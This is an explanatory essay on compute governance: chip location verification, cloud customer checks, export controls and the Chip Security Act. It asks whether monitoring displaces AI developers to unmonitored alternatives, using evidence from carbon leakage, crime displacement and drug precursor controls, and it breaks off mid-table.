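# Does monitoring the AI supply chain push developers toward unmonitored alternatives?

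## How chips, cloud services and licences are used to monitor AI development

Monitoring the AI supply chain means collecting information about who holds or uses the computing power behind advanced AI systems, and for what. Governments already collect some of it through export licences and reporting rules. Legislators and researchers have proposed much more, such as location checks on exported chips and identity checks on cloud customers. Critics reply that developers who dislike scrutiny will move to unmonitored chips, countries or techniques. The dispute is over how often that happens and whether it can leave things worse than no monitoring.

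Monitoring differs from restriction, which means denying someone chips, cloud access or permission to train a model. Policies often combine the two, but the distinction is useful because a developer might accept a register but try to evade a ban.

### Why overseers watch computing power

Computing power, which people in the field call "compute", is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, using a vast body of text and other data. A Californian law begins to apply at 10^26 FLOP. The usual yardstick for chips is the Nvidia H100, and analysts express mixed stocks of chips in "H100-equivalents". An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic common in training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so one chip would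 need almost 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Thirty thousand would need a little over three months, provided that fast cables linked them closely enough to work as one machine.

Leading AI models are developed in very large data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes facilities that house tens of thousands of specialised AI chips and have such high upfront costs that many developers rent capacity from a cloud company.

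AI chips come from very few firms. Nvidia designs most of them, and Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on decades of know-how, which keeps newcomers out. China, where Huawei is the best-known designer, is trying to build its own supply.

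Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the standard case for monitoring compute. Outsiders can detect big training runs because they need physical sites that draw a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply a particular buyer. Operations can be counted, which gives a rough measure of how capable the resulting model may be. Data and code are harder to detect, withhold and count, because a copy takes almost no effort to make, fits on a disk and leaves the original in place. But an overseer who knows how much compute went into a model still does not know what the model can do. Ansari adds that the whole approach depends on chipmaking being concentrated, which may not last.

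### Chips: registers, inspections and pings

The simplest form of monitoring is a register of each advanced chip's location and current holder. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) observed that neither exporters nor US Commerce Department officials could reliably tell who possessed AI chips after export. A register would fill that gap only to the extent that its entries were truthful, and it would not record what the chips compute. The United States has no compulsory register, but a bill now before Congress would allow one.

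Inspectors check the entries by visiting the data centre, counting the chips and comparing serial numbers. They learn what was in the hall that day, but not what happened there the week before. US officials visit some foreign buyers, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, has very little staff and money for these visits, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nvidia plans to send its own inspectors, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

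Location verification is a way to check on a chip without a visit. The version with the most support relies on signal delay. Satellite positioning would be the obvious choice, but it is easy to fake and its signals often fail to get through data-centre walls. Instead, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message over the internet. The chip answers with a cryptographic signature that only it can produce, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes a time t, the chip's distance d from the server obeys

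d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, and the division by two accounts for the journey out and back.

Suppose a company exported a chip to Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in that city sends the chip a message and gets a reply 5 milliseconds later. Because the signal can't travel faster than light, the chip must be within 750 km of the server. Signals in optical fibre move at about two thirds of the speed of light, so the true distance is probably under 500 km. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 km away, would take at least 12 milliseconds to reply. The reply time therefore rules out China without showing which building the chip is in.

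A chip's response time gives only a maximum distance. Network congestion can make the chip look further away than it is, but nothing can make it look nearer as long as the signing key stays inside it. A fast response therefore shows that the chip is nearby, while a slow one is only a reason to investigate further. Smugglers would gain little by deliberately delaying responses. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that this would make the range of possible locations suspiciously wide, perhaps the entire globe. The key is less certain to stay inside the chip, because a determined state might have the highly specialised tools needed to extract it.

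Using several landmarks narrows down the location, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China. The cost looks small. Transformer cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

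The overseer can use the ping to estimate the chip's location, but not to determine what the chip is running or who is using it remotely from another country.

No law in force requires location verification as of December 2026, but Nvidia, the dominant chip seller, has begun to require it. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, the younger cloud companies that buy its chips and rent them out, must run its Fleet Intelligence software to show where their chips are. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes how the software combines data from the servers with signal delay, and reports that it already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia sells millions of data-centre chips a year, so most are not yet covered. Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no start date for the requirement.

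Counting a chip's operations, which would show whether a large training run had taken place, is much further off. Designers have proposed tamper-resistant meters on the chip, but Ansari classes them as research because there is no working prototype. Leading chip firms would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop one, and it would take another four years for enough metered chips to come into use. The H100 has internal counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against anyone who wants to cheat.

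### Cloud: customer checks and usage records

Cloud companies that rent chips to developers bill by use, so they already record which chips a customer had, for how many hours and how the machines were connected. Heim and colleagues argue that these records are enough to establish a job's type (a large training run, say, as opposed to answering users' questions) and how much compute it used. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. However, those classifiers were tested on customers who were not hiding anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who were.

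A cloud provider cannot see what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test without opening the customer's code and files. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will one day let customers prove such facts without disclosing the rest. A provider's billing system also doesn't show what a customer rents elsewhere or does in its own data centres. In-house computing is a particular problem because several of the leading AI developers are large cloud companies or have close partnerships with them. Heim and colleagues would count such in-house supply as cloud provision, so that a firm could not avoid the rules by supplying its own computing power.

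Usage records are tied to an account, which can belong to a shell company. Customer checks, often called know-your-customer (KYC) rules and modelled on banking rules, are meant to address this problem. The provider must establish who the customer is, who ultimately owns the business and what it wants the compute for. The overseer can then link usage to a name, but still relies on the customer's word about the purpose.

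Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was the closest the United States came to a general customer check. It called for cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari treats the order as proof that such reporting can work administratively. That seems too strong a conclusion, because the scheme lasted less than fifteen months and was never tested on a customer with a serious reason to lie.

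Narrower checks have since appeared. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires US licences for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and a data centre can hardly comply without finding out where its customers are headquartered. According to a report in The Information, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, Nvidia also requires neoclouds to submit lists of their customers, with each one's capacity needs, before it allocates them any chips. Nvidia has not published the terms and declined to comment.

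Heim and colleagues write that their scheme depends on adoption by many countries, because otherwise AI work may move to places with looser oversight.

### Export licences and compute thresholds

Export licences let a government both restrict and monitor sales. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to send the most advanced AI chips, defined by performance limits, to China, and it extended the controls a year later. These rules remain in force, but what officials will approve changes often. For instance, Faisal (2026) explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia's H200 can be exported to China case by case, while its newer and faster Blackwell chips cannot.

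Before a sale, officials learn from the licence application who wants which chips, where they are supposed to go and what the buyer says they are for. Ansari criticises the export controls for relying on an ability to verify the end user after the sale, and to notice when chips slip through a third country, that the controls themselves do not provide. CNAS described enforcement as resting on exporters who check buyers against an official blacklist, a check that any unlisted buyer passes.

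Compute thresholds apply to developers rather than chips. A developer whose model exceeds a legally set amount of training compute takes on extra duties but doesn't need permission first. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets it at 10^26 FLOP and requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state. Both laws are in force as of December 2026. The cluster of 30,000 H100s described earlier would reach the European threshold in about ten days.

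Ansari found that the EU, US federal and British arrangements all rely on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical means of confirming the figures or finding undeclared training runs. Cloud records could help, though not with developers who own their chips. Under one proposal Ansari describes, cloud providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total nears a legal threshold, without looking at code or data.

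Fixed thresholds also become outdated. According to figures Ansari cites, the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about twenty months, so a threshold that covers only a handful of the largest models when legislators set it will soon cover many more. Better training methods also let developers get the same abilities from less compute, so some models that worry regulators may fall below the threshold.

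### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal for monitoring chips after export is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

Under that version, the Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every controlled AI chip that goes abroad. The mechanism would have to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" such as China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text at length. The mechanism could be periodic on-site audits or ping-based location verification, and Commerce would decide which to require. Commerce would also be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of the location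 and user of every exported chip.

A plain reading supports two criticisms from Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience. First, "periodic" inspections are not surprise inspections, so an operator who knows the date can prepare. Second, the timetable has slipped. The May 2025 bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days for the basic requirement, and stronger mechanisms could now come as late as four years after enactment.

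A less noticed change is to the reporting duty. The 2025 text from the House Select Committee on China required an exporter to report if it obtained credible information that a chip had gone astray. The committee's version requires a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone astray. Exporters would then have to report a chip that simply didn't respond, so the technology would have to meet a much higher standard.

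The chip industry has opposed tracking mandates on technical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, recalled that Nvidia's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. He said this in a November interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

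This account is one sponsor's memory of private talks, reported second-hand, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. But it fits what the company has said and done in public. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and less than three weeks after Foster's interview Nvidia announced that it would require its own customers to use such software. That makes it hard to argue that verification is infeasible. It is easier to argue that it is untested, since nobody has run these checks across the world's stock of chips, let alone against owners who want them to fail.

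Whether the Chip Security Act becomes law now depends on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. In July legislators moved to add the Chip Security Act to the defence bill, along with two bills that would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the move (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, approved the three bills on 3 December, and he was the last legislator whose approval they needed. Faisal, relaying Bloomberg, wrote the next day that the text of the defence bill could come out within the week. As of 5 December there was no sign of the text, so the Chip Security Act remains a proposal.

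The final wording may well differ from the committee's. On 28 June Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's lead sponsor in the House, proposed adding a revised text to the defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). The revised text is softer in places, saying only that Commerce "may" impose the reporting duty. It exempts chips inside the United States and does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or physical changes to the hardware. Commerce would also assess every year how foreign AI chips compare with American ones. It could waive the requirements altogether if chips outside the scheme became plentiful enough and it found that the security mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, ran against national security and left a problem that its other export powers could not fix.

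## Displacement, leakage and backfire: the argument and its four premises

Huizenga's waiver reflects a common worry that buyers who dislike monitoring will take their business elsewhere. Some surely will. But the argument needs several more steps to get from a few developers leaving to the world being worse off, and most of the dispute is about those steps.

### Defining the terms

Displacement occurs when a measure causes activity to move to an unmonitored alternative (another supplier, country or technique). If a developer switches to a rival chip because it is cheaper, the switch is not evidence against tracking. Abandoning a project is not displacement either, because the activity ends.

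Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, usually by asking whether offenders pushed off one street by police move to the next. *Defining Displacement*, an American guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, calls displacement "benign" if the relocated crime does less harm than before and "malign" if it makes matters worse. In its example, a crackdown prevents 100 crimes in one area and leads to 50 extra crimes in another, for a net reduction of 50.

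Leakage is the share of a measure's intended effect that displacement cancels, which is 50% in that example. The term comes from climate policy. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, defines carbon leakage as the rise in emissions outside the countries that act to reduce them, divided by the fall in emissions inside those countries. At 100% the measure leaves global emissions unchanged, and above 100% it raises them.

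Backfire means that total expected harm is higher with the measure than without it, which is leakage above 100%. A measure backfires only if the displaced activity becomes more dangerous than it would have been without monitoring. If every developer moved abroad and carried on exactly as before, leakage would be 100% and the overseer would have wasted its money, but the danger would be no greater.

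A developer that leaves a monitored cloud disappears from the overseer's view, but without monitoring the overseer would not have been watching that developer either. The move therefore makes things worse than having no monitoring only if it destroys visibility that would have existed anyway, such as ordinary billing records that a court could demand.

Climate researchers have estimated leakage often enough to give a sense of its usual size. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, pooled 25 modelling studies and found rates from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Leakage can be negative because clean technology developed under a carbon price may spread to firms that don't pay it. The IPCC cited one earlier model with rates from 25% to 130%, but thought the high end unlikely because governments tend to exempt the industries most likely to leave.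 These estimates are mostly forecasts from economic models, and making steel is very different from training AI, but they suggest that leakage is usually partial and that backfire is unusual.

### The argument and the objections to it

Spelled out, the argument that monitoring AI compute backfires has four premises:

1. Monitoring costs some actors enough to make them move.
2. An unmonitored alternative exists at a price they will pay.
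3. The actors who move are the ones whose activity matters.
4. Their activity does more harm after the move than it would have done without the measure.

The first two are enough for displacement. Backfire needs all four.

The obvious objection to the premise about cost is that monitoring is cheap. The worldwide network of landmark servers described earlier would cost at most $12.5 million a year, or a few dollars for each data-centre chip that Nvidia sells. *The Chip Security Act*, a statement of support from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says that the bill lets chipmakers choose any feasible method, and that confidence about where chips end up would make it easier to export more of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, argues that checks on cloud customers would put almost no privacy burden on consumers if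 they were limited to direct buyers of very large capacity.

But distrust may put buyers off more than expense does. Transformer reports that Nvidia sees fears of backdoors and tracking as one problem, a loss of trust among overseas customers. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify location, but objects to a government mandate because it would suggest that Washington controls American AI products. If that is right, the same software could drive away more customers when a government requires it than when a seller does.

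Nvidia's new requirement covers young cloud companies outside the United States but not those inside, so a fall in foreign orders relative to American ones would support the premise. However, such a fall could also be due to a new licensing rule that covered foreign data centres with Chinese customers from the same month.

Whether an alternative exists depends on how much of the supply the monitoring covers. *Secure Line Readout* (2026), from the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, reports that two analysts, Craig Singleton and Ryan Fedasiuk, think the United States and its allies still control the choke points in the chip supply. If they are right, a developer that leaves has no good alternative. The climate models are consistent with this reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that when a scheme covered another ten percentage points of world emissions, the estimated leakage rate fell by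 almost five points. In one study they reviewed, leakage caused by firms losing business to foreign competitors fell from 28% to 3% if China joined Europe's effort.

Whether an alternative is adequate also depends on the developer's needs. A developer who needs a few hundred chips may find them in many places, but one who needs 30,000 linked together will not. The most useful evidence is therefore how much evaders pay above the normal price and how much computing power they get for it.

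The premise about who moves looks plausible at first, because developers with something to hide have the most reason to leave. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, written for Tech Policy Press, government relations strategist Hoefer (2025) makes the related complaint that chip tracking would burden responsible American companies, while sophisticated smuggling networks would carry on much as before.

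Hoefer's point counts against backfire. If the worst actors already evade the controls, tracking cannot displace them, and the measure is wasteful rather than dangerous. Compute monitoring would also miss some dangerous actors entirely. Heim and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than a thousandth of the Californian threshold. A harmful specialised model of that size would escape notice without its developer having to move. The developers of the most capable models would find it hardest to leave because they need so much computing power. That leaves the developers in between, who are large enough to come under the rules but small enough to get away from them. To find out whether this group includes the developers who matter for safety, researchers would have to compare the past safety records of those who left with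 those who stayed.

The last premise, that moving makes a developer more dangerous, is the hardest to establish. A new data centre might have weaker security, making the developer's model easier to steal. The developer might also avoid outside testers in order to stay hidden, or settle in a country whose authorities would not act on a warning. But the unmonitored alternative is usually worse for the developer, because slower or more expensive chips mean less training, which generally means a weaker model. A proper test would track developers before and after a move and compare them with similar developers that never faced monitoring. This is hard to do when the developers that moved have gone where nobody collects data.

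### The condition for backfire

These considerations fit into one inequality. Take a group of actors and set the harm that each would be expected to cause without monitoring at 1. Once the measure is in force, they divide as follows:

| Response | Share of the group | Harm per actor |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | q | 0 |
| Move | d | 1 + k |
| Stay | 1 − d − q | 1 − e |

Here e is the fraction by which monitoring cuts the harm of those who stay, and k is the fraction by which moving changes the harm of those who leave. A k of 0.5 means that movers do 50% more harm than they would have done without the measure. Average harm under the measure is

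d(1 + k) + (1 − d − q)(1 − e)

and the measure backfires if this is more than 1. Multiplying out and cancelling gives

d·k > q + e(1 − d − q)

The left side is the extra harm from movers, and the right side is the harm avoided because some actors stop and others behave better. If k is zero or negative and monitoring doesn't make the stayers worse, the left side can't exceed the right, so the measure cannot backfire however many actors leave. Even if k is positive, the measure may not backfire. For example, if 10% move, nobody stops and the rest become 5% less harmful, it backfires only if the movers' harm rises by more than 45%.

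In the same notation, leakage is the harm that turns up outside the monitoring divided by the harm that disappears inside it:

leakage = d(1 + k) / (q + d + e(1 − d − q))

This passes 100% exactly when the inequality holds.

The table counts all actors equally, but some are more dangerous than others, so the shares should be measured by expected harm instead of headcount. One reckless developer might be 1% of the group but account for half the expected harm. If that developer alone moves, d is 0.5.

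Moving to an alternative may remove safeguards, which raises k, but a costly or weak alternative limits what the developer can build, which lowers k. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and the alternative costs twice as much per operation, so the developer gets half the computing power. Assuming harm is proportional to compute, k would be positive only if the developer became more than twice as dangerous per operation.

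That proportionality is a rough assumption. Some dangers may appear only above a certain level of capability, so halving the compute could remove nearly all of the danger or hardly any of it. The value of k can also change over time, since a poor alternative that improves every year would lower the movers' harm at first but might not do so later.

The inequality also leaves out newcomers. Movers bring money to unmonitored suppliers, who may use it to grow, cut prices and attract customers who had never faced monitoring. Climate economists describe a similar effect, in which some countries burn less fuel, its world price falls and other countries burn more. Newcomers can also join the evaders. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a British review of displacement research, reports that port employees in Rotterdam became involved in cocaine trafficking after the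 port tightened its security. A fuller version of the condition would add the newcomers' harm to the left side.

### A tracker that denies nobody anything

Most measures in use combine monitoring with restriction, so it is hard to tell which of the two developers are avoiding. Heim and colleagues separate three uses of compute governance, of which only the first is monitoring: seeing who is developing AI, deciding who gets computing power, and enforcing rules.

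A thought experiment can isolate the effect of monitoring itself: suppose every advanced chip had a tracker that reported its location and user to an overseer. The data would never leak, the tracker would cost nothing and have no off switch, and nobody would use the information to refuse a sale or punish anyone. Which developers would still leave for unmonitored alternatives?

Ordinary companies would have little reason to switch to unmonitored alternatives, because the example removes their usual objections: expense, delay, stolen secrets and remote shutdown. Even smugglers would have little to fear, since there is no penalty. Three groups would still leave. Some people wouldn't believe the promises, though an independent inspection of the hardware might persuade them. Others would expect a later government to break the promises, and would want legal guarantees. The third group rejects foreign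 tracking on principle, and probably nothing would change their minds.

So most of the displacement that critics blame on monitoring probably comes from restriction, either existing or expected. Monitoring still contributes, because overseers want it partly so that they may act on the data, and developers know that. A tracker whose data nobody ever acted on would help a government estimate how much computing power exists, but it would give developers little reason to behave better, so e would be close to zero.

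Supporters of the Chip Security Act present it as close to the private tracker. The Center for AI Safety says that location data would stay with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It rejects comparisons with the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. Its description fits the bill as introduced in 2025 better than the committee's version, which has a wider reporting duty. In either version, the bill would still differ greatly from the private tracker, because its checks are meant to enforce a ban on certain buyers and the tracker denies nobody anything.

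The strongest claims of backfire concern restriction. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, argues that three years of tightening controls on chips and chipmaking machines did not give the United States a lasting lead over China, and may have helped erode the lead it had. It notes that downloadable Chinese models went from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures show that Chinese models became popular, which could easily be because they were cheap and good. They can't show what China would have built with unlimited American chips. Even if the article is right about restriction, a register of chips would not necessarily have the same effect.

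Better evidence on monitoring would come from buyers who are monitored but not banned from buying chips, such as a company in a friendly country that must run location software but can buy as many chips as it likes.

### Evidence from crime prevention

Police have long heard the objection that crime simply moves elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of "situational" crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or riskier through measures such as better locks or lighting. They found that displacement was the exception and that, when it occurred, it was smaller on average than the reduction in crime. They also looked for the opposite effect, "diffusion of benefits", where crime falls among nearby targets outside the project.

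The evaluations contained 572 separate checks for these side effects. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results by type:

| What might change | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
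| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement and diffusion tied overall only because of the figures for place. In the other four categories together, displacement appeared in 28% of checks and diffusion in 17%. This matters for AI because developers may change their equipment or technique as well as their location. Even so, displacement appeared in at most 36% of checks in any category.

Later reviews mostly agree. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) examined 65 studies of police concentrating on small high-crime places. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of 78 tests, and the surrounding area was more likely to share the benefits than to take on displaced crime. *The effects of hot spots policing on violence* (Turchan and Braga, 2024) found less violence in the treated places and no evidence that it had moved. *Displacement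 of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies, found that displacement also seems uncommon when the police target larger areas.

CREST reports a higher figure than Guerette and Bowers, with 38 of the 69 studies that looked for displacement (55%) finding some sign of it. The difference is probably partly due to how results were counted. If a study checked for several kinds of displacement and found one, CREST would count it as one positive study, while Guerette and Bowers would count one positive check among several. Diffusion appeared in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for it, although researchers may have looked mainly where they expected to find it.

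The main evidence on the other side comes from a 2016 experiment in Bogotá, where the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to receive eight months of doubled police patrols, better city services, both or neither. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) found modest effects on the treated streets and signs that crime, especially property crime, had moved nearby. They could rule out a reduction in total crime of more than 2%. In an earlier working paper, Blattman and colleagues suggested that crimes with a sustained motive move more readily than crimes of passion.

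AI developers have a sustained motive, are well funded and know their industry, whereas many offenders give up because they don't know where else to go or don't want to make the effort. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to move than casual offenders are. Displacement could well be more common in AI, then, than in the crime studies. But moving may be harder for a developer, which might have to find thousands of chips and rewrite its software for them, than for a burglar, who can walk to the next street.

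The reviews may also miss some displacement, because offenders may move to jurisdictions where researchers have no data or switch to crimes that are harder to detect. This matters a great deal here, since a developer that moves to escape monitoring is looking for a place where it won't be observed. The reviews also mostly count crimes, and CREST criticizes studies for rarely comparing the harm a project prevents with the harm it produces. Criminology therefore offers some guidance on d and very little on k.

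### Whether developers will get round any single control

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, makes the broadest sceptical case, warning that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It gives three reasons. Demand for AI makes chip smuggling profitable, and Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serve as grey markets. Developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. And countries now compete on how widely they use AI, for which smaller models are often good enough.

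The first two reasons support the premise that alternatives exist, but they do not show that controls have no effect. Chatham House accepts that export controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. It does not conclude that governments should stop monitoring, and it recommends several layers of control: compute thresholds, limits on what users can ask of advanced models and how much, and checks on who reaches those models through the cloud. It argues that getting round all of them at once would be much harder than getting round one or two.

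However, all three layers would miss a developer with its own chips and its own model in a country with no threshold. Chatham House does say that the layers need shared rules among allies, because circumvention tends to happen in the gaps between national systems. It also encourages countries to build AI infrastructure that Washington does not control. That may protect them from abrupt changes in American policy, but it would create more suppliers who might not take part in the monitoring.

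Hoefer is more sceptical of chip tracking in particular, calling it infeasible at scale, a security risk and easy to fool. The feasibility claim has become much weaker since May 2025. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points to demonstrations of delay-based checks on H100s, and Nvidia's own location software is already in use. His point that location reveals little without context remains stronger, since a chip in Singapore could be serving an American cloud company or an intermediary with ties to China. He proposes more monitoring of other kinds, including closer vetting of customers, tighter oversight of resellers and better monitoring of cloud services.

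*Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* (2026), a column from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more pessimistic. It argues that no technical fix is permanent and that too much control and too little both fail, which leaves the United States with little choice but to innovate faster than its rivals.

FDD Action draws the opposite lesson from much the same evidence. Its briefing cites a US indictment over the diversion of more than $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers as proof that Chinese buyers are going to extraordinary lengths, and as a reason to tighten enforcement. The evidence partly supports both readings. Buyers would be unlikely to take such risks if they had an equally good legal source, so the controls must be hindering them. But the servers were still diverted, and the indictment does not show how many more would have reached China without controls.

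## Drug precursor controls: how much of the effect substitution cancels

Researchers who study illegal drugs also have to work out what would have happened without controls. Since the late 1980s, governments have tracked and restricted the chemicals that drug makers need. Each rule took effect on a known date in a known place, so researchers can compare prices, arrests and hospital admissions before and after it. Economists have directly estimated leakage under one set of American laws.

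### From sales records to bans

Strictly, a precursor is a chemical that becomes part of the finished drug. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which many cold medicines contain, are precursors of methamphetamine. Drug makers also need "essential chemicals" that do not end up in the product, such as potassium permanganate for cocaine and acetic anhydride for heroin. In policy discussions, "precursor" usually covers both kinds. Many of these chemicals have large lawful markets, so governments have seldom banned them and have mostly tried to keep them from reaching illegal drug makers.

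The lightest controls apply to wholesalers. The US Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, in force from November 1989, required importers, manufacturers and distributors to keep sales records, open them to inspectors, report losses and suspicious deals, and give 15 days' notice of large imports and exports. Retail rules, which came later, cap how much cold medicine a customer can buy, put the packets behind the counter, and require the buyer to show identification and the shop to keep a logbook. Oregon and Mississippi then required a prescription, and in 2008 Mexico banned ephedrine and pseudoephedrine except for officially approved purposes such as research.

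Most of these measures do more than monitor. The 1989 law, for example, required record-keeping and also let officials suspend shipments and disqualify customers.

A producer who loses a supplier can quit, switch to another chemical or process, or get the old chemical illegally. In *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, Giommoni (2024) expects at least a temporary shortage in each case, which raises the drug's price and leads users to buy less. Price is therefore the main sign of whether a control has affected users or only inconvenienced some producers.

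### Fourteen successes in 37 attempts

The broadest evidence comes from Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* They searched 13 databases, screened more than 11,000 results and kept 26 studies, which together evaluated 37 interventions. They judged 14 of the interventions effective and 23 ineffective.

Twenty-four of the 26 studies are interrupted time series. The researcher takes a monthly or yearly figure, such as hospital admissions, projects the trend from before the rule and checks whether the figure departs from it afterwards. Something else that happened at the same time may have caused the change, and Giommoni and colleagues rated that risk as high in seven of the studies. They did not average the results because the outcomes and markets studied varied too much.

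They found three reasons for failure:

- Some rules covered chemicals that drug makers hardly used. A 2005 American rule on mixtures containing acetic anhydride had no visible effect on heroin, probably because producers were using the pure chemical, which the 1989 law already covered.
- Some rules affected only small producers. Large methamphetamine laboratories do not buy their ingredients at the local pharmacy.
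- In other cases suppliers found new sources or routes. When the Czech Republic tightened its rules in 2009, arrests and hospital admissions for non-fatal poisonings didn't fall. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, suggest that the trade passed to more organised groups, which bought in neighbouring countries with looser rules.

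Only the last of these is displacement. A rule that covers the wrong chemical fails even if no one switches to a substitute, so the 23 failures can't all count as evidence that substitution defeats controls.

The count of 14 successes may also be too high. Four are American state laws that Giommoni and colleagues count as effective because police found fewer laboratories. Two studies of these laws also checked the price of methamphetamine and found no change, although a third, described below, estimated a rise. If success means that users found the drug scarcer or more expensive, there may have been only ten. Another two successes are a federal law that took effect in August 1995 and the closure of a chemical supplier in the middle of that year. Both get credit for a fall of about half in Californian hospital admissions, but this was probably the same fall counted twice.

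Even so, measures aimed at suppliers and wholesalers worked more often than retail measures. Both supplier closures worked, as did five of the ten wholesale measures, but only seven of the 25 retail measures did. Without the four state laws, only three of the remaining 21 retail measures worked.

Twenty of the studies are American and 23 concern methamphetamine. None covers fentanyl, and the latest intervention studied dates from 2010. Nearly all the studies treat each law as a single package, which is the most serious gap for the question of monitoring. Nobody has separated the effect of keeping records from the effect of letting officials stop a shipment, or checked whether the rules that worked best were the ones officials enforced hardest.

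### Why some shortages lasted and others did not

The effective measures differed greatly in how long they worked.

| Measure | Drug | Reported effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wholesale law, 1989 | Heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2 to 5 years |
| US wholesale law, 1989 | Cocaine | Price up 36%, purity down 4% | 1 to 2 years |
| US supplier closure, 1995 | Methamphetamine | Price tripled, hospital admissions halved | 4 to 18 months |
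| US sodium permanganate rule, 2006 | Cocaine | Price doubled, past-year use down 32% | Little or no recovery after 5 to 8 years |
| Mexican supplier closure, 2007 | Methamphetamine | US past-year use down 35% | Partial recovery by 2013 |

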